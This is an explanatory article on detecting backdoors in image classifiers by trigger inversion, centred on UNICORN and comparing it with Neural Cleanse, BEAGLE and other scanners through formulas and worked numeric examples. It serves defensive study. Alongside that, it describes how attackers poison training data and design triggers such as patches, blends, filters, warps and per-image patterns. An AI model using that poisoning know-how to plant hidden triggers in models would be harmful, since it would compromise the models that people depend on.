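# Unified backdoor trigger inversion with learned input transformations

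## Backdoors in image classifiers and how defenders look for their triggers

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into such a model. The model labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture has been changed in a particular way, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose beforehand, called the target label. Defenders can look for backdoors in a finished model by trigger inversion, which means searching for a change to the input that would activate a backdoor, without having seen the attacker's trigger. For some years, this search was limited to fixed pixel patterns. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) extended it to colour filters, warps and other triggers by learning a transformation of the image along with the trigger.

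The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector for US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. With each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), the detector misread more than 90% of the stop signs. In a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

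### How attackers plant a backdoor

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target label and mixes them back in. Because these images share only the trigger, the model learns to predict the target label from the trigger alone. The attack can work with few altered images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 to a face-recognition set of about 600,000, without knowing anything about the model or the rest of the data. The trained model then classified more than 90% of faces with the trigger as the target person.

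Anyone who looks through the training data can spot a poisoned image if its label is wrong, such as a "7" labelled "3". *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. But the attack requires altering many images. On handwritten digits, it needed at least a fifth of the target class, and success dropped quickly below that.

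A malicious supplier has more options because it controls the training procedure as well as the data, and several of the subtler triggers below depend on that control. Gu and colleagues describe one customer who sends a dataset to an outside company for training, and another who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. A supplier can also edit a model's weights directly to plant a backdoor, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Adapting a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US model on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the old trigger.

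### Why accuracy tests miss it

Buyers usually check a model on held-out images, which carry no trigger. The digit-recognition backdoors that Gu and colleagues built raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Wang, Yao and colleagues reported similar results on four recognition tasks in *Neural Cleanse*. Their backdoored traffic-sign model classified 96.51% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.83% for a model without an injected backdoor. The largest drop in accuracy across the four tasks was 2.62 percentage points.

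The attack shows up only in a different figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying images that the model assigns to the target label. For that traffic-sign model it was 97.40%. A defender cannot compute this rate for the injected trigger, the one the attacker used, because the defender does not have it. The defender can compute it for the recovered trigger, the one the search finds. Because the search looks for inputs that force a label, a high rate means that the recovered trigger works, but does not show that it resembles the injected trigger.

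### What the defender has to work with

In the threat model that Wang and colleagues adopt for UNICORN, the defender has the complete model and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, by default ten per class. The defender can run the model on any input, read its internal values, and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The defender has not seen the trigger and does not know the target label, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same assumptions in *BAN*, a later detection method, and state explicitly that the defender lacks the training data. A company that downloads somebody else's model is in roughly this position. It cannot clean the training data because it does not have it, and screening inputs at run time would mean waiting for an attacker to use the trigger.

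The defender can still infer that an attacker wants altered images to look like the originals, since a person might otherwise notice the change. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures this resemblance by comparing two images region by region for brightness, contrast and structure, and identical images score 1. A search can therefore use SSIM to avoid candidate triggers that badly distort the image. However, SSIM only roughly approximates human perception. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) argue in *BppAttack* that it does not match human vision, though all three later used it in UNICORN.

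Defenders can also look for signs of a backdoor in a network's intermediate features, which are the activation values at a chosen inner layer. Here, this is usually the last convolutional layer, the last to apply small local filters before the final decision. In their traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in this layer that became active only when the trigger was present. The Neural Cleanse experiments gave similar evidence one layer before the output. When Wang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor and set all the others to zero, the attack still worked.

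### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch that forces a label

Most trigger inversion descends from Neural Cleanse, which dates from 2019. For one candidate target label, it solves the following problem, here in the notation that Xu and colleagues use:

minimise over m and t:  ℒ( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t ), yₜ ) + λ·|m|

The expression inside f is a clean image x with a trigger on it. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, shared by all its colour channels, and the pattern t is an image of the same size as x. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and the two mix at values in between. For example, with a mask value of 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 and a pattern value of 0 give 180.

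The classifier f then labels the altered image. The loss ℒ is cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives high probability to yₜ, the label under test. The last term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values and measures how much of the image the trigger overwrites. The weight λ sets how much trigger size counts relative to the classification loss. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to yₜ. Gradient descent updates m and t over all the clean images together and does not change the model.

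The method depends on the size penalty. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) explains that with no bound on size, a trigger exists for every label, since it could cover the entire picture. A trigger therefore might be evidence of a backdoor only if it is unusually small. Making a clean model classify any picture as a stop sign should take a large change. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the change needed is no larger than the attacker's own trigger.

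Since the target label is unknown, the defender runs the search once per label and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. The comparison uses the median because one outlier hardly moves it. The defender finds each mask's distance from the median size, takes the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. A mask's anomaly index is its own distance divided by this scaled value. In an invented example, a ten-label model gives masks of size 15, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 104, 108, 112 and 118. The median size is 100 and the median distance is 9, so the smallest mask has an index of 85 ÷ 13.3, or about 6.4. No other label has an index above 1.4. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

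The search has weaknesses even for simple patches. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues argue that because m and t are multiplied together and the search must adjust both at once, it tends to get stuck at poor solutions with many faint mask values. They tried it on a normally trained model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, looking for a trigger that makes the model classify planes as dogs. The trigger it found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the images. Their own search, which drops the mask, found one that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%. This example also shows that a model nobody attacked can have a small, effective trigger, which Tao and colleagues call a natural backdoor. Such triggers make it harder to tell from trigger size whether a model was attacked. Liu, Lee and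 colleagues (2019), in their paper on a competing scanner, *ABS*, add that Neural Cleanse needs many clean images and a small trigger to do well.

### Seven triggers

The BadNets trigger is a small patch of fixed colours pasted over a fixed spot in the image. In the UNICORN experiments, Wang and colleagues use a 3 × 3 yellow square in the upper right corner and leave all other pixels unchanged.

In the blend attack, Chen and colleagues mix a second picture faintly into the whole image, as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the second picture (a Hello Kitty drawing or random noise), and α is its strength. The Neural Cleanse formula can express this blend with a mask equal to α everywhere, but the mask is large. At α = 0.2 on a 32 × 32 image, its size is about 205, compared with 9 for the yellow patch.

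The sinusoidal signal, SIG, is a faint set of light and dark stripes. Barni and colleagues add Δ·sin(2πjf/w) to each pixel, where j is the pixel's column, w is the image width, f is the number of waves across the image and Δ is their amplitude. For traffic signs, they trained with f = 6 and Δ = 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The stripes are identical in every image, but a mask and pattern can only approximate them because they are added to the pixels instead of replacing them.

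A filter trigger recolours the whole photograph, as Instagram's filters do. Wang and colleagues test the filters named 1977, Kelvin and Moon, and credit the attack to Liu and colleagues. The npm library *CSSgram*, which imitates such filters on web pages, gives an idea of how they work. It adjusts the picture, then blends a colour or gradient over it. The steps are the same for every image, but how a pixel changes depends on its original colour.

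*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger. It draws random shifts on a 4 × 4 grid, smooths them into a shift for every pixel, and fills each location with the colour found a short distance away in the original. The same shifts apply to every image, but the pixel changes depend on the image's content, so a patch of plain sky hardly changes while an edge moves. Training also includes images with other random warps and correct labels, so that the model responds to the trigger warp and not to warping in general. Without these images, the model learned pixel-level traces of the warp instead, and Neural Cleanse could detect the backdoor.

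BppAttack, by Wang and colleagues, reduces an image's colour depth. By default it cuts each colour channel from 8 bits to 5, which leaves 32 levels instead of 256 and changes a value of 100, for instance, to about 99. It then applies dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours and hides the resulting bands of colour. The process isn't random, but the rounding errors depend on the picture, so each image changes differently. People asked to tell the altered images from the originals were wrong 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

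*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduces IAD, which trains a second network to generate a separate trigger pattern for each image. It also trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still correctly labeled 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger, while the matching trigger succeeded 99.32% of the time. Neural Cleanse looks for a single small pattern that works on all images, and IAD has no such pattern.

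A fixed pixel mask and pattern cannot reproduce even a warp or a filter, which are less extreme triggers than IAD's. The Neural Cleanse formula gives each location one mixing weight and one colour, which are the same for every image. A warp may move a bright pixel to a location in one photograph and a dark pixel to the same location in another, which a single colour cannot reproduce. A filter that raises contrast makes light pixels lighter and dark pixels darker, whereas mixing in a fixed colour can only bring them closer together. A search limited to this formula may still find something that fools the model on some images, but it cannot find the attacker's trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods built on static patterns miss models whose trigger is a change of image style. UNICORN keeps the mask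 and pattern, but also learns the image representation in which to apply them.

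## Describing any trigger as a change made in a transformed image

UNICORN's definition of a trigger puts a transformation around the Neural Cleanse formula. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an image x with the trigger on it becomes

x̃ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t ),  where φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

The input transformation φ maps the image from pixels to another representation. The mask m and the pattern t work there as they do on pixels in Neural Cleanse, and φ⁻¹ then maps the result back to pixels. Under the condition on the right, applying φ and then φ⁻¹ leaves an image unchanged, so the mask and pattern account for the whole difference between x and x̃. If φ itself leaves every image unchanged, the definition reduces to the Neural Cleanse formula.

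A row of four grey pixels with brightness 200, 120, 60 and 30 can illustrate both a patch and a blend. Neither needs a transformation, so φ leaves the row unchanged. For a white patch on the last pixel, the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the pattern's last value is 255. The row becomes 200, 120, 60, 255, and the pattern's other three values have no effect. For a blend of strength 0.2, the mask is 0.2 everywhere and the pattern is the second picture, say 0, 100, 200, 255. The first pixel becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 160, and the whole row becomes 160, 116, 88, 75.

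Blurring the row does need a transformation. Suppose φ replaces each neighbouring pair of pixels (a, b) with its average, (a + b)/2, and its half-difference, (a − b)/2. The inverse, φ⁻¹, recovers a by adding these two numbers and b by subtracting the half-difference from the average. The row 200, 120, 60, 30 becomes (160, 40) and (45, 15). In this representation, the blur is a fixed overwrite, like the patch. A mask that covers only the half-differences, with a pattern of 0, changes the pairs to (160, 0) and (45, 0), which φ⁻¹ converts to 160, 160, 45, 45. How much a pixel's brightness changes depends on its neighbour. A 200 beside a 120 falls to 160, while a 200 beside a 40 would fall to 120. No mask and pattern applied directly to the pixels can do this, because they always change a given brightness at a given position to the same value.

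Averages and differences are a very simple frequency representation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, gives frequency representation as its example of a transformed space. It summarises UNICORN's idea as substituting elements in the input space. That describes a patch well, but it fits a blend less well because a blend keeps most of each original value.

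### The four spaces

Wang and colleagues sort the eight attacks in their experiments into four spaces. The patch, the blend and the SIG stripes are in pixel space. The three Instagram filters are in signal space, because the attacker runs the picture through an image-processing step. WaNet is in feature space, with the warp as the feature, and BppAttack is in numerical space, because it changes how finely numbers record each colour. Wang and colleagues write out φ only for pixel space, where it leaves the image unchanged. The other three names describe what the attacker alters. The search learns a transformation from scratch each time rather than trying the four spaces in turn.

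For some of these attacks, a suitable φ is easy to find by hand. For an attack that reduces colour depth without dithering, φ can split each value into the nearest permitted level and a remainder. With 32 levels, a brightness of 100 splits into about 99 and 1. Overwriting the remainder with 0 and adding the two parts gives about 99.

Filters that raise contrast are harder, because mixing a fixed colour into the pixels always draws light and dark together. A change of representation gets round this. For a pixel of brightness v, let φ(v) = 1/(v − 128), with m = 1/6 and t = 0. The mask shrinks φ(v) by a sixth, which makes the distance from v to 128 a fifth larger. A pixel of 178 becomes 188 and one of 78 becomes 68, as a contrast filter would have it. (A pixel of exactly 128 needs a rule of its own.)

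The SIG stripes fit pixel space only roughly, although Wang and colleagues place them there. With the brightest possible pattern, 255, a mask value of about 0.078 raises a black pixel by 20 but a pixel of 200 by only about 4. Where a stripe adds 20, the representation φ(v) = 2^(−v/20) gives an exact fit with m = 1/2 and t = 0. A pixel of 60 becomes 1/8, the mask halves this to 1/16, and φ⁻¹ returns 80. With φ(v) = 0.99^(v/20), a mask value of only 0.01 has the same effect. A small mask means a small change to the picture in Neural Cleanse, but not when the search also covers φ.

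### If the two functions undo each other in both directions

In all of these examples, φ also undoes φ⁻¹, so encoding the stamped image again gives back the edited representation. The definition requires only that converting an image from pixels to the representation and back returns the same image. Requiring both directions would exclude some triggers, as two short derivations show. These derivations are not in the UNICORN paper, but they follow from its formula.

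Write A(z) = (1 − m) ⊙ z + m ⊙ t for the masking step, so that the whole trigger is F(x) = φ⁻¹(A(φ(x))). Stamping an image twice gives

F(F(x)) = φ⁻¹( A( φ( φ⁻¹( A(φ(x)) ) ) ) ) = φ⁻¹( A( A(φ(x)) ) )

where φ and φ⁻¹ cancel in the middle. Suppose that every mask value is either 0 or 1. A second pass of A then overwrites the same values with the same pattern and changes nothing, so A(A(z)) = A(z) and therefore F(F(x)) = F(x). Stamping twice must equal stamping once.

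A yellow patch meets this condition, since pasting it again over itself changes nothing. So does a reduction in colour depth, because after the first pass every pixel is already at a permitted level. A warp does not, because applying it again shifts the image further. If it fetches each pixel's colour from half a pixel to the left, applying it twice fetches the colour from about a full pixel to the left. An exact warp therefore cannot fit the formula with a mask of zeros and ones and two functions that each undo the other.

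The condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Suppose stamping a trigger F twice gives the same result as stamping it once. Let φ(x) be the pair (F(x), x − F(x)), and let φ⁻¹ add the two parts. Replacing the second part with 0 and applying φ⁻¹ gives F(x). Applying φ to F(x) gives (F(x), 0), which is the edited representation. The colour-depth example above is one such case.

Mask values between 0 and 1 allow more triggers, though still not all of them. Each stamp then moves the masked values part of the way towards the pattern, and the next stamp moves them further. For example, two blends of strength 0.2 equal one blend of strength 0.36. The stripes and the contrast filter require such masks, and the argument above does not rule out a warp that uses one.

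A horizontal flip is an unlikely trigger for an attacker to choose, but it makes a good test because it undoes itself: F(F(x)) = x. Write z for φ(x). If the two functions cancel in both directions, then A(A(z)) = z. For a single value zᵢ in the representation, the masking step multiplies its distance from the pattern by 1 − mᵢ, and two steps multiply it by (1 − mᵢ)². The flip therefore requires

(1 − mᵢ)² (zᵢ − tᵢ) = zᵢ − tᵢ

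With mᵢ between 0 and 1, this holds only if mᵢ = 0 or if zᵢ already equals tᵢ. In both cases the masking step leaves zᵢ unchanged. This is true of every value, so A(z) = z and F(x) = x. The flip therefore changes nothing, which is possible only if the image is its own mirror image.

The equation has one other solution, mᵢ = 2. With the averages and half-differences used for the blur, a mask value of 2 and a pattern of 0 turn a half-difference of 40 into −40, which flips the pair 200, 120 to 120, 200. A search that keeps its mask between 0 and 1 cannot reach this solution.

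### If only one direction holds

With the definition as Wang and colleagues wrote it, these limits disappear. Let F be any function that turns one image into another. Give the representation one more value than the image has, and define

φ(x) = (x, 0),  φ⁻¹(x, 0) = x,  φ⁻¹(x, 1) = F(x)

φ adds an extra value to the image x, which acts as a switch and starts at 0. φ⁻¹ returns x unchanged when the switch is 0, as the definition requires, and returns the triggered image F(x) when it is 1. If the mask is 1 at the switch and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern is 1 at the switch, the masking step turns (x, 0) into (x, 1), and φ⁻¹ returns F(x). A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so this mask covers one value in 3,073, or about 0.03% of the representation.

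The two derivations above do not apply here because encoding F(x) gives (F(x), 0), not the edited (x, 1). The second stamp treats F(x) as a fresh image, so a second warp moves the pixels further and a second flip restores the original, as they should.

The trick also works without a larger representation. Suppose that φ leaves the image unchanged, and that φ⁻¹ does too unless the first value is an impossible brightness such as −50, in which case it fills in that value from its neighbour and applies F. Clean images never contain −50, so they still return unchanged. The mask again covers one value, and the only drawback is that F's input lacks the image's original first value.

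F could be a warp, a flip or the network that draws a new IAD pattern for each image. It could also ignore its input and return a photograph of a stop sign, which even a clean model would classify as a stop sign. Because the formula alone excludes no transformation, what a search finds depends mainly on its other constraints and on how the optimisation proceeds. For example, UNICORN's similarity constraint requires the result to look like the original under SSIM, which excludes the stop-sign photograph and most flips but allows a slight warp.

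Wang and colleagues do not give this argument, but they warn that searching for a trigger directly yields general transformations that are not specific to the injected backdoor. They therefore add a further constraint on the classifier's intermediate features.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor by four conditions and leaves the form of the trigger open. The model has to be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger has to cause the intended misclassification, the same transformation has to work on most of the victim's images, and a person has to see the same object before and after. None of these conditions requires an attacker, and Tao and colleagues found 315 triggers that met them in 56 normally trained models from the Internet. One was a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, which made an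 ordinary ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the validation images to the target class. This patch fits the Neural Cleanse formula without any transformation. Since that narrow formula already covers triggers nobody planted, one that also covers warps and filters will include more of them, and it will depend more on constraints to separate them from the attacker's.

### Networks trained to undo each other

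UNICORN's implementation does not guarantee that its learned transformation is invertible, although Wang and colleagues, like many others, describe it that way. Searching over functions directly is difficult, so they use two neural networks, P in place of φ and Q in place of φ⁻¹, and train them by gradient descent. Both are UNets, a standard design for turning one image into another. One term of the loss penalises the difference between Q(P(x)) and x until it falls below 0.01. Q therefore approximately undoes P on images like the defender's clean ones, but P need not undo Q.

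When the search applies a trigger, Q receives (1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t, which in general is not the encoding of any clean image. The reconstruction term does not measure Q's output on such inputs, so Q can reconstruct clean images faithfully and still do almost anything to edited ones, like φ⁻¹ in the switch example. Measuring how closely P(Q(z)) matches z on edited representations would help show whether trained networks behave this way, but Wang and colleagues do not report this.

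Other networks are invertible by construction. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, built one from additive coupling layers to model the distribution of images. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ + c(x₁)

To go back, it computes

x₁ = y₁,  x₂ = y₂ − c(y₁)

The function c can be anything, including a large neural network, and need not be invertible. The first part passes through unchanged, so encoding and decoding compute the same c and the subtraction cancels the addition. If c(v) = v²/100, the pair (60, 30) becomes (60, 66), and subtracting 36 from 66 gives back 30. Decoding and re-encoding also preserves edits. If the masking step changes the 66 to 100, decoding gives (60, 64), and encoding that pair gives (60, 100) again.

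Since one layer leaves half of its input unchanged, Dinh and colleagues stack several and swap the two halves each time. Every value can influence every other only with at least three layers, and they generally use four. *VINA* (2026), a paper on invertible networks, describes how the fixed split limits such a network's flexibility. Invertible residual networks, which add a limited correction to their input at each step, are more flexible, but their inverse has to be approximated numerically.

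Researchers in image translation have already replaced the usual pair of networks, trained to undo each other, with a single invertible network. *Cycle-free CycleGAN using Invertible Generator for Unsupervised Low-Dose CT Denoising* (2021), for example, denoises CT scans with one invertible generator made of coupling layers. No trigger search appears to have done the same, though the literature is large and may contain one.

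Such a search could not include the switch, because coupling layers keep the number of values fixed, and the layers and their inverses undo each other in either order on every input. The search would also have the limits derived above. With a mask of zeros and ones, it could approximate WaNet's warp but not reproduce it exactly. Exact invertibility would not let a defender remove the trigger from an image either, because the original value is lost wherever the mask is 1, whichever representation it was in.

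### Other ways to write a trigger as a function

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) uses the plainest notation, in which a trigger is a function μ that takes an input and returns a backdoored version of it. Two search methods follow this closely by training a single image-to-image network to act as μ.

FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues introduced a year before UNICORN, uses one UNet for the trigger and keeps its output close to the original image in mean squared error. Its mask and pattern apply to the intermediate features of the classifier under test instead of the image. The search sets the pattern to the average of the masked features over the images that the UNet produces, and penalises variation around that average. Feature values have no natural range or meaning, so a search over features alone could settle on a combination that no real picture produces. FeatureRE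 uses the UNet to tie the features to actual images.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, which also trains one generator G and limits the distance between G(x) and x. The trigger for image x is the difference G(x) − x. BTI-DBF first learns a mask over the classifier's features, chosen so that the selected features suffice for correct answers on clean images and the rest lead to wrong answers. It then trains G to preserve the selected features and change the rest. It does not search each label in turn.

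UNICORN's formula can express any trigger that a single generator can, because any generator G can take the place of F in the switch construction. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including UNICORN, have to assume a particular form for the trigger, such as the mix of mask and pattern, and that this often makes the recovered trigger inaccurate. As a claim about UNICORN's formula, this is too strong, but the form may still matter in practice, since gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others. Xu and colleagues found that UNICORN's recovered triggers for IAD differ markedly from the injected ones in feature space, but they compared complete methods, so their result cannot show whether the form, the constraints or the optimisation caused the difference.

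In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues point out that nothing limits the size of BTI-DBF's feature mask, so the optimisation tends to push every mask value to 1. If the mask covers all the features, the generator in the second step has none left to change and can minimise its loss by returning the image untouched. They replaced the first step with the corresponding step from their own method, which solved the problem. BTI-DBF does not assume a fixed form for the trigger, but its results still vary with the trigger. In *REFINE* (2025), it recovers a BadNets patch, but its result for a blended picture is far from the actual trigger. In *Checkerboard* (2026), it finds no consistent target for a faint pattern across the whole image.

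*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used the encode, edit and decode structure before UNICORN did, to generate triggers and retrain models to resist them. Its encoder is an existing ImageNet network, and its decoder was trained to turn that network's features back into pictures. Both stay fixed for every model under examination, and the search adjusts only a layer between them. UNICORN instead changes the encoder and decoder in every search and keeps the form of the edit fixed, as a mask and a pattern. Tao and colleagues chose a fixed pair because training a decoder for each model's own features would need that model's training data and a great deal of computing. UNICORN doesn't need the training data because its encoder and decoder only have to reproduce the defender's few clean images.

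In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) change the pixels of one clean image directly, by gradient descent towards the target class, instead of learning a transformation function. To keep the search from ending in meaningless noise, they run it on a smoothed version of the classifier that resists small perturbations. Because the smoothed classifier constrains the search, the method needs few variables and no elaborate penalties on the trigger. But the result is a change to one image, and if the trigger depends on the image, that change does not show the defender how to apply the trigger to others.

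### BEAGLE: choosing between a patch and a transformation

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses two formulas rather than one general one, and chooses between them based on the data. It starts with evidence that a UNICORN user lacks, a few images that an attacker has actually used (ten per model in the experiments). The target label is known, and the method splits each image into a clean picture and a trigger.

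The first formula is the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse. Wherever the mask is below 1, it can be inverted by subtracting m ⊙ t from the stamped image and dividing by 1 − m. In the earlier blend, the third pixel went from 60 to 88, and (88 − 0.2 × 200) ÷ 0.8 gives back 60. Under a solid patch, where the mask is 1, the division becomes 0 ÷ 0 and the original cannot be calculated.

The second formula is for triggers that alter the whole picture. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 block centred on the old pixel, plus a constant, and every location has its own weights. For example, a shift of half a pixel to the left has a weight of 0.5 on the centre and 0.5 on one neighbour. A filter that only rescales a colour channel has the same weights at every location, and only the centre weight is non-zero. The formula has 30,720 adjustable numbers for a 32 × 32 colour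 image, so Cheng and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the weights similar at neighbouring locations. Because the formula has no simple inverse, they estimate the clean picture with a generative network trained on natural images.

This form is narrower than UNICORN's. It cannot give a pixel a colour from more than one pixel away, and it treats the red, green and blue channels separately, so it cannot exactly reproduce a filter that turns a picture grey. A trigger recovered in this form can still work. On an ImageNet model backdoored with the greyish Gotham filter, BEAGLE's trigger succeeded on 99% of images.

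If a defender fixes the form of a trigger in advance and makes it too narrow, a scanner can fail to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Cheng and colleagues tested the ABS scanner in a setting that describes a filter as one linear change of colour. On sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, the scanner was right 90% of the time for the Nashville filter, which changes colours in roughly that way, but only 60% for the Toaster filter and 55% for WaNet, compared with 50% for guessing.

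BEAGLE runs both formulas for a few steps and keeps the one with the higher attack success rate. Cheng and colleagues tried two versions of each. The patch formula used either a mask of zeros and ones or an even mix across the image, and the transformation was either simple or complex enough to follow a local warp. The reflection attack in their test overlays a second picture, like a reflection in glass.

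| Injected trigger | Patch, mask of zeros and ones | Patch, even mix | Simple transformation | Complex transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99% | 87% | 42% | 82% |
| Reflection | 76% | 96% | 71% | 74% |
| Instagram filter | 52% | 85% | 98% | 68% |
| WaNet warp | 84% | 78% | 74% | 97% |

The matching form has the highest success rate in every row, by between 12 and 20 percentage points. The other forms still do surprisingly well. A plain patch, which cannot reproduce a warp, made the WaNet model give the target label on 84% of clean images, and an even blend made the model with the filter trigger do so on 85%. A defender who tried only one of these forms would have found a trigger that usually works, but could not have told from its success rate that the attacker had used a different kind.

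## Setting up and running the search

Like Neural Cleanse, UNICORN tests one label at a time. A CIFAR-10 model therefore requires ten searches, all over the same 100 clean images by default (ten per class), and a model for the 200-class ImageNet subset in the UNICORN experiments requires 200. Each search jointly learns the networks P and Q, the mask m, the pattern t and a second mask, m′, which selects some of the intermediate features of the model under test.

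### The procedure

Wang and colleagues present the search as a set of formulas, which amount to these steps:

1. Choose a candidate target label yₜ.
2. Create P and Q, two UNets with the same design but separate weights. Give the image mask m, the pattern t and the feature mask m′ starting values, for example at random.
3. Take a batch of clean images x. Compute the reconstructions Q(P(x)) and the stamped images x̃ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t).
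4. Run the frozen model on the stamped images and record its output and intermediate features. Record the features of some other clean images, x′, as well.
5. Compute the five loss terms. Four of them have a threshold. Set the weight of each of these four to zero if the candidate trigger meets the threshold, and to a fixed large value if it does not.
6. Add up the weighted terms, compute the gradient of the total, and move P, Q, m, t and m′ a small step in the direction that reduces it. Keep the mask values between 0 and 1.
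7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times, then measure the attack success rate on images that the search did not use.
8. Go back to step 1 with the next label and start all five parts afresh.

"Frozen" means that the gradient passes through the model to P, Q, m, t and m′ but does not change the model's weights. The formulas draw x from all the clean images, including those already in the candidate class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. An accurate model assigns these images to that class without any trigger, so a defender can leave them out to avoid inflating the success rate.

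The UNICORN paper does not name an optimiser, a learning rate or a number of steps, although Wang and colleagues have released their code. Their FeatureRE paper does, and the two searches are similar enough that its settings are a reasonable starting point. Wang and colleagues run FeatureRE for up to 400 rounds on batches of 128 images, which is more clean images than a CIFAR-10 defender has by default. They use Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the UNet and 0.1 for the mask. Adam moves each value by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a mask value can go from 0 to 1 in about ten steps, while a network weight moves by about 0.4 at most in 400 steps. FeatureRE also updates the UNet first and then the mask in every round, whereas UNICORN updates everything at once.

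### What the two networks do

A UNet takes an image and returns another of the same size. The first half of the network applies small filters and shrinks the result in stages, so that each value summarises a larger and larger area. The second half enlarges it in stages. At each size, a direct link copies values from the first half into the second, which preserves fine detail that the shrinking would lose. The UNet was designed for medical imaging, to mark which pixels of a scan belong to a given structure.

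The direct links make it easy for P and Q to pass a picture through almost unchanged, as the reconstruction loss requires. The shrinking and enlarging let each output pixel depend on a wide area of the input, so the networks can also shift colours sideways, as a warp does, or treat a pixel differently according to its surroundings.

### The objective

In the notation of the earlier formulas, with f for the model under test, the search minimises

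ℒ_inv = ℒ( f(x̃), yₜ ) + w₁·‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂·‖m‖ − w₃·SSIM(x̃, x) + w₄·ℒ_dis

The first term is the classification loss, which always has a weight of 1. If it is cross-entropy, as in Neural Cleanse, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

The second term, the reconstruction loss, compares each clean image with the result of passing it through P and Q. Its default threshold, α, is 0.01. Wang and colleagues do not say how they scale the pixels or which distance measure they use, and both greatly affect how much error this threshold allows. If the loss is the average absolute difference on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.01 allows about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. If it is the mean squared error, which FeatureRE uses to compare images, 0.01 allows a typical error of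 0.1, or about 25 levels.

Even a tolerance of 2.5 levels leaves room for a trigger. Rounding a colour channel to 32 levels, as BppAttack does before dithering, changes a pixel by about 2 levels on average. P and Q could learn to do this rounding on every image while the mask stayed empty, and the reconstruction loss would remain below its threshold. The networks alone would then produce the recovered trigger, without the mask or pattern.

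The third term is the size of the mask, which has to stay below β, set at 10% of the representation. If the representation has the same height and width as a 32 × 32 image, and the mask has one value per position, the limit is about 102. The mask for the yellow patch is well below that, but the pixel mask for a blend of strength 0.2 is twice the limit. UNICORN can find such a blend only in a representation where a smaller mask has the same effect, as in the stripes example.

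The fourth term is the SSIM score between the stamped image and the original. It is subtracted because a higher score is better, and its threshold, γ, is 0.85. The fifth term, the disentanglement loss, is the only one that uses the model's internal activations.

### The disentanglement loss

Wang and colleagues added this loss to keep the search from settling on general changes to the picture. It rests on the assumption that some features in a backdoored model respond to the trigger and others to the ordinary content of the picture, and that once the first group detects the trigger, the second group no longer affects the answer.

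The method splits the model in two at an inner layer. The first part, h, turns an image x into a list of feature values, h(x), called the activation vector. The second part, g, turns the activation vector into a label. The method then expresses the activation vector as the sum of a compromised activation vector, A_c, and a benign one, A_b.

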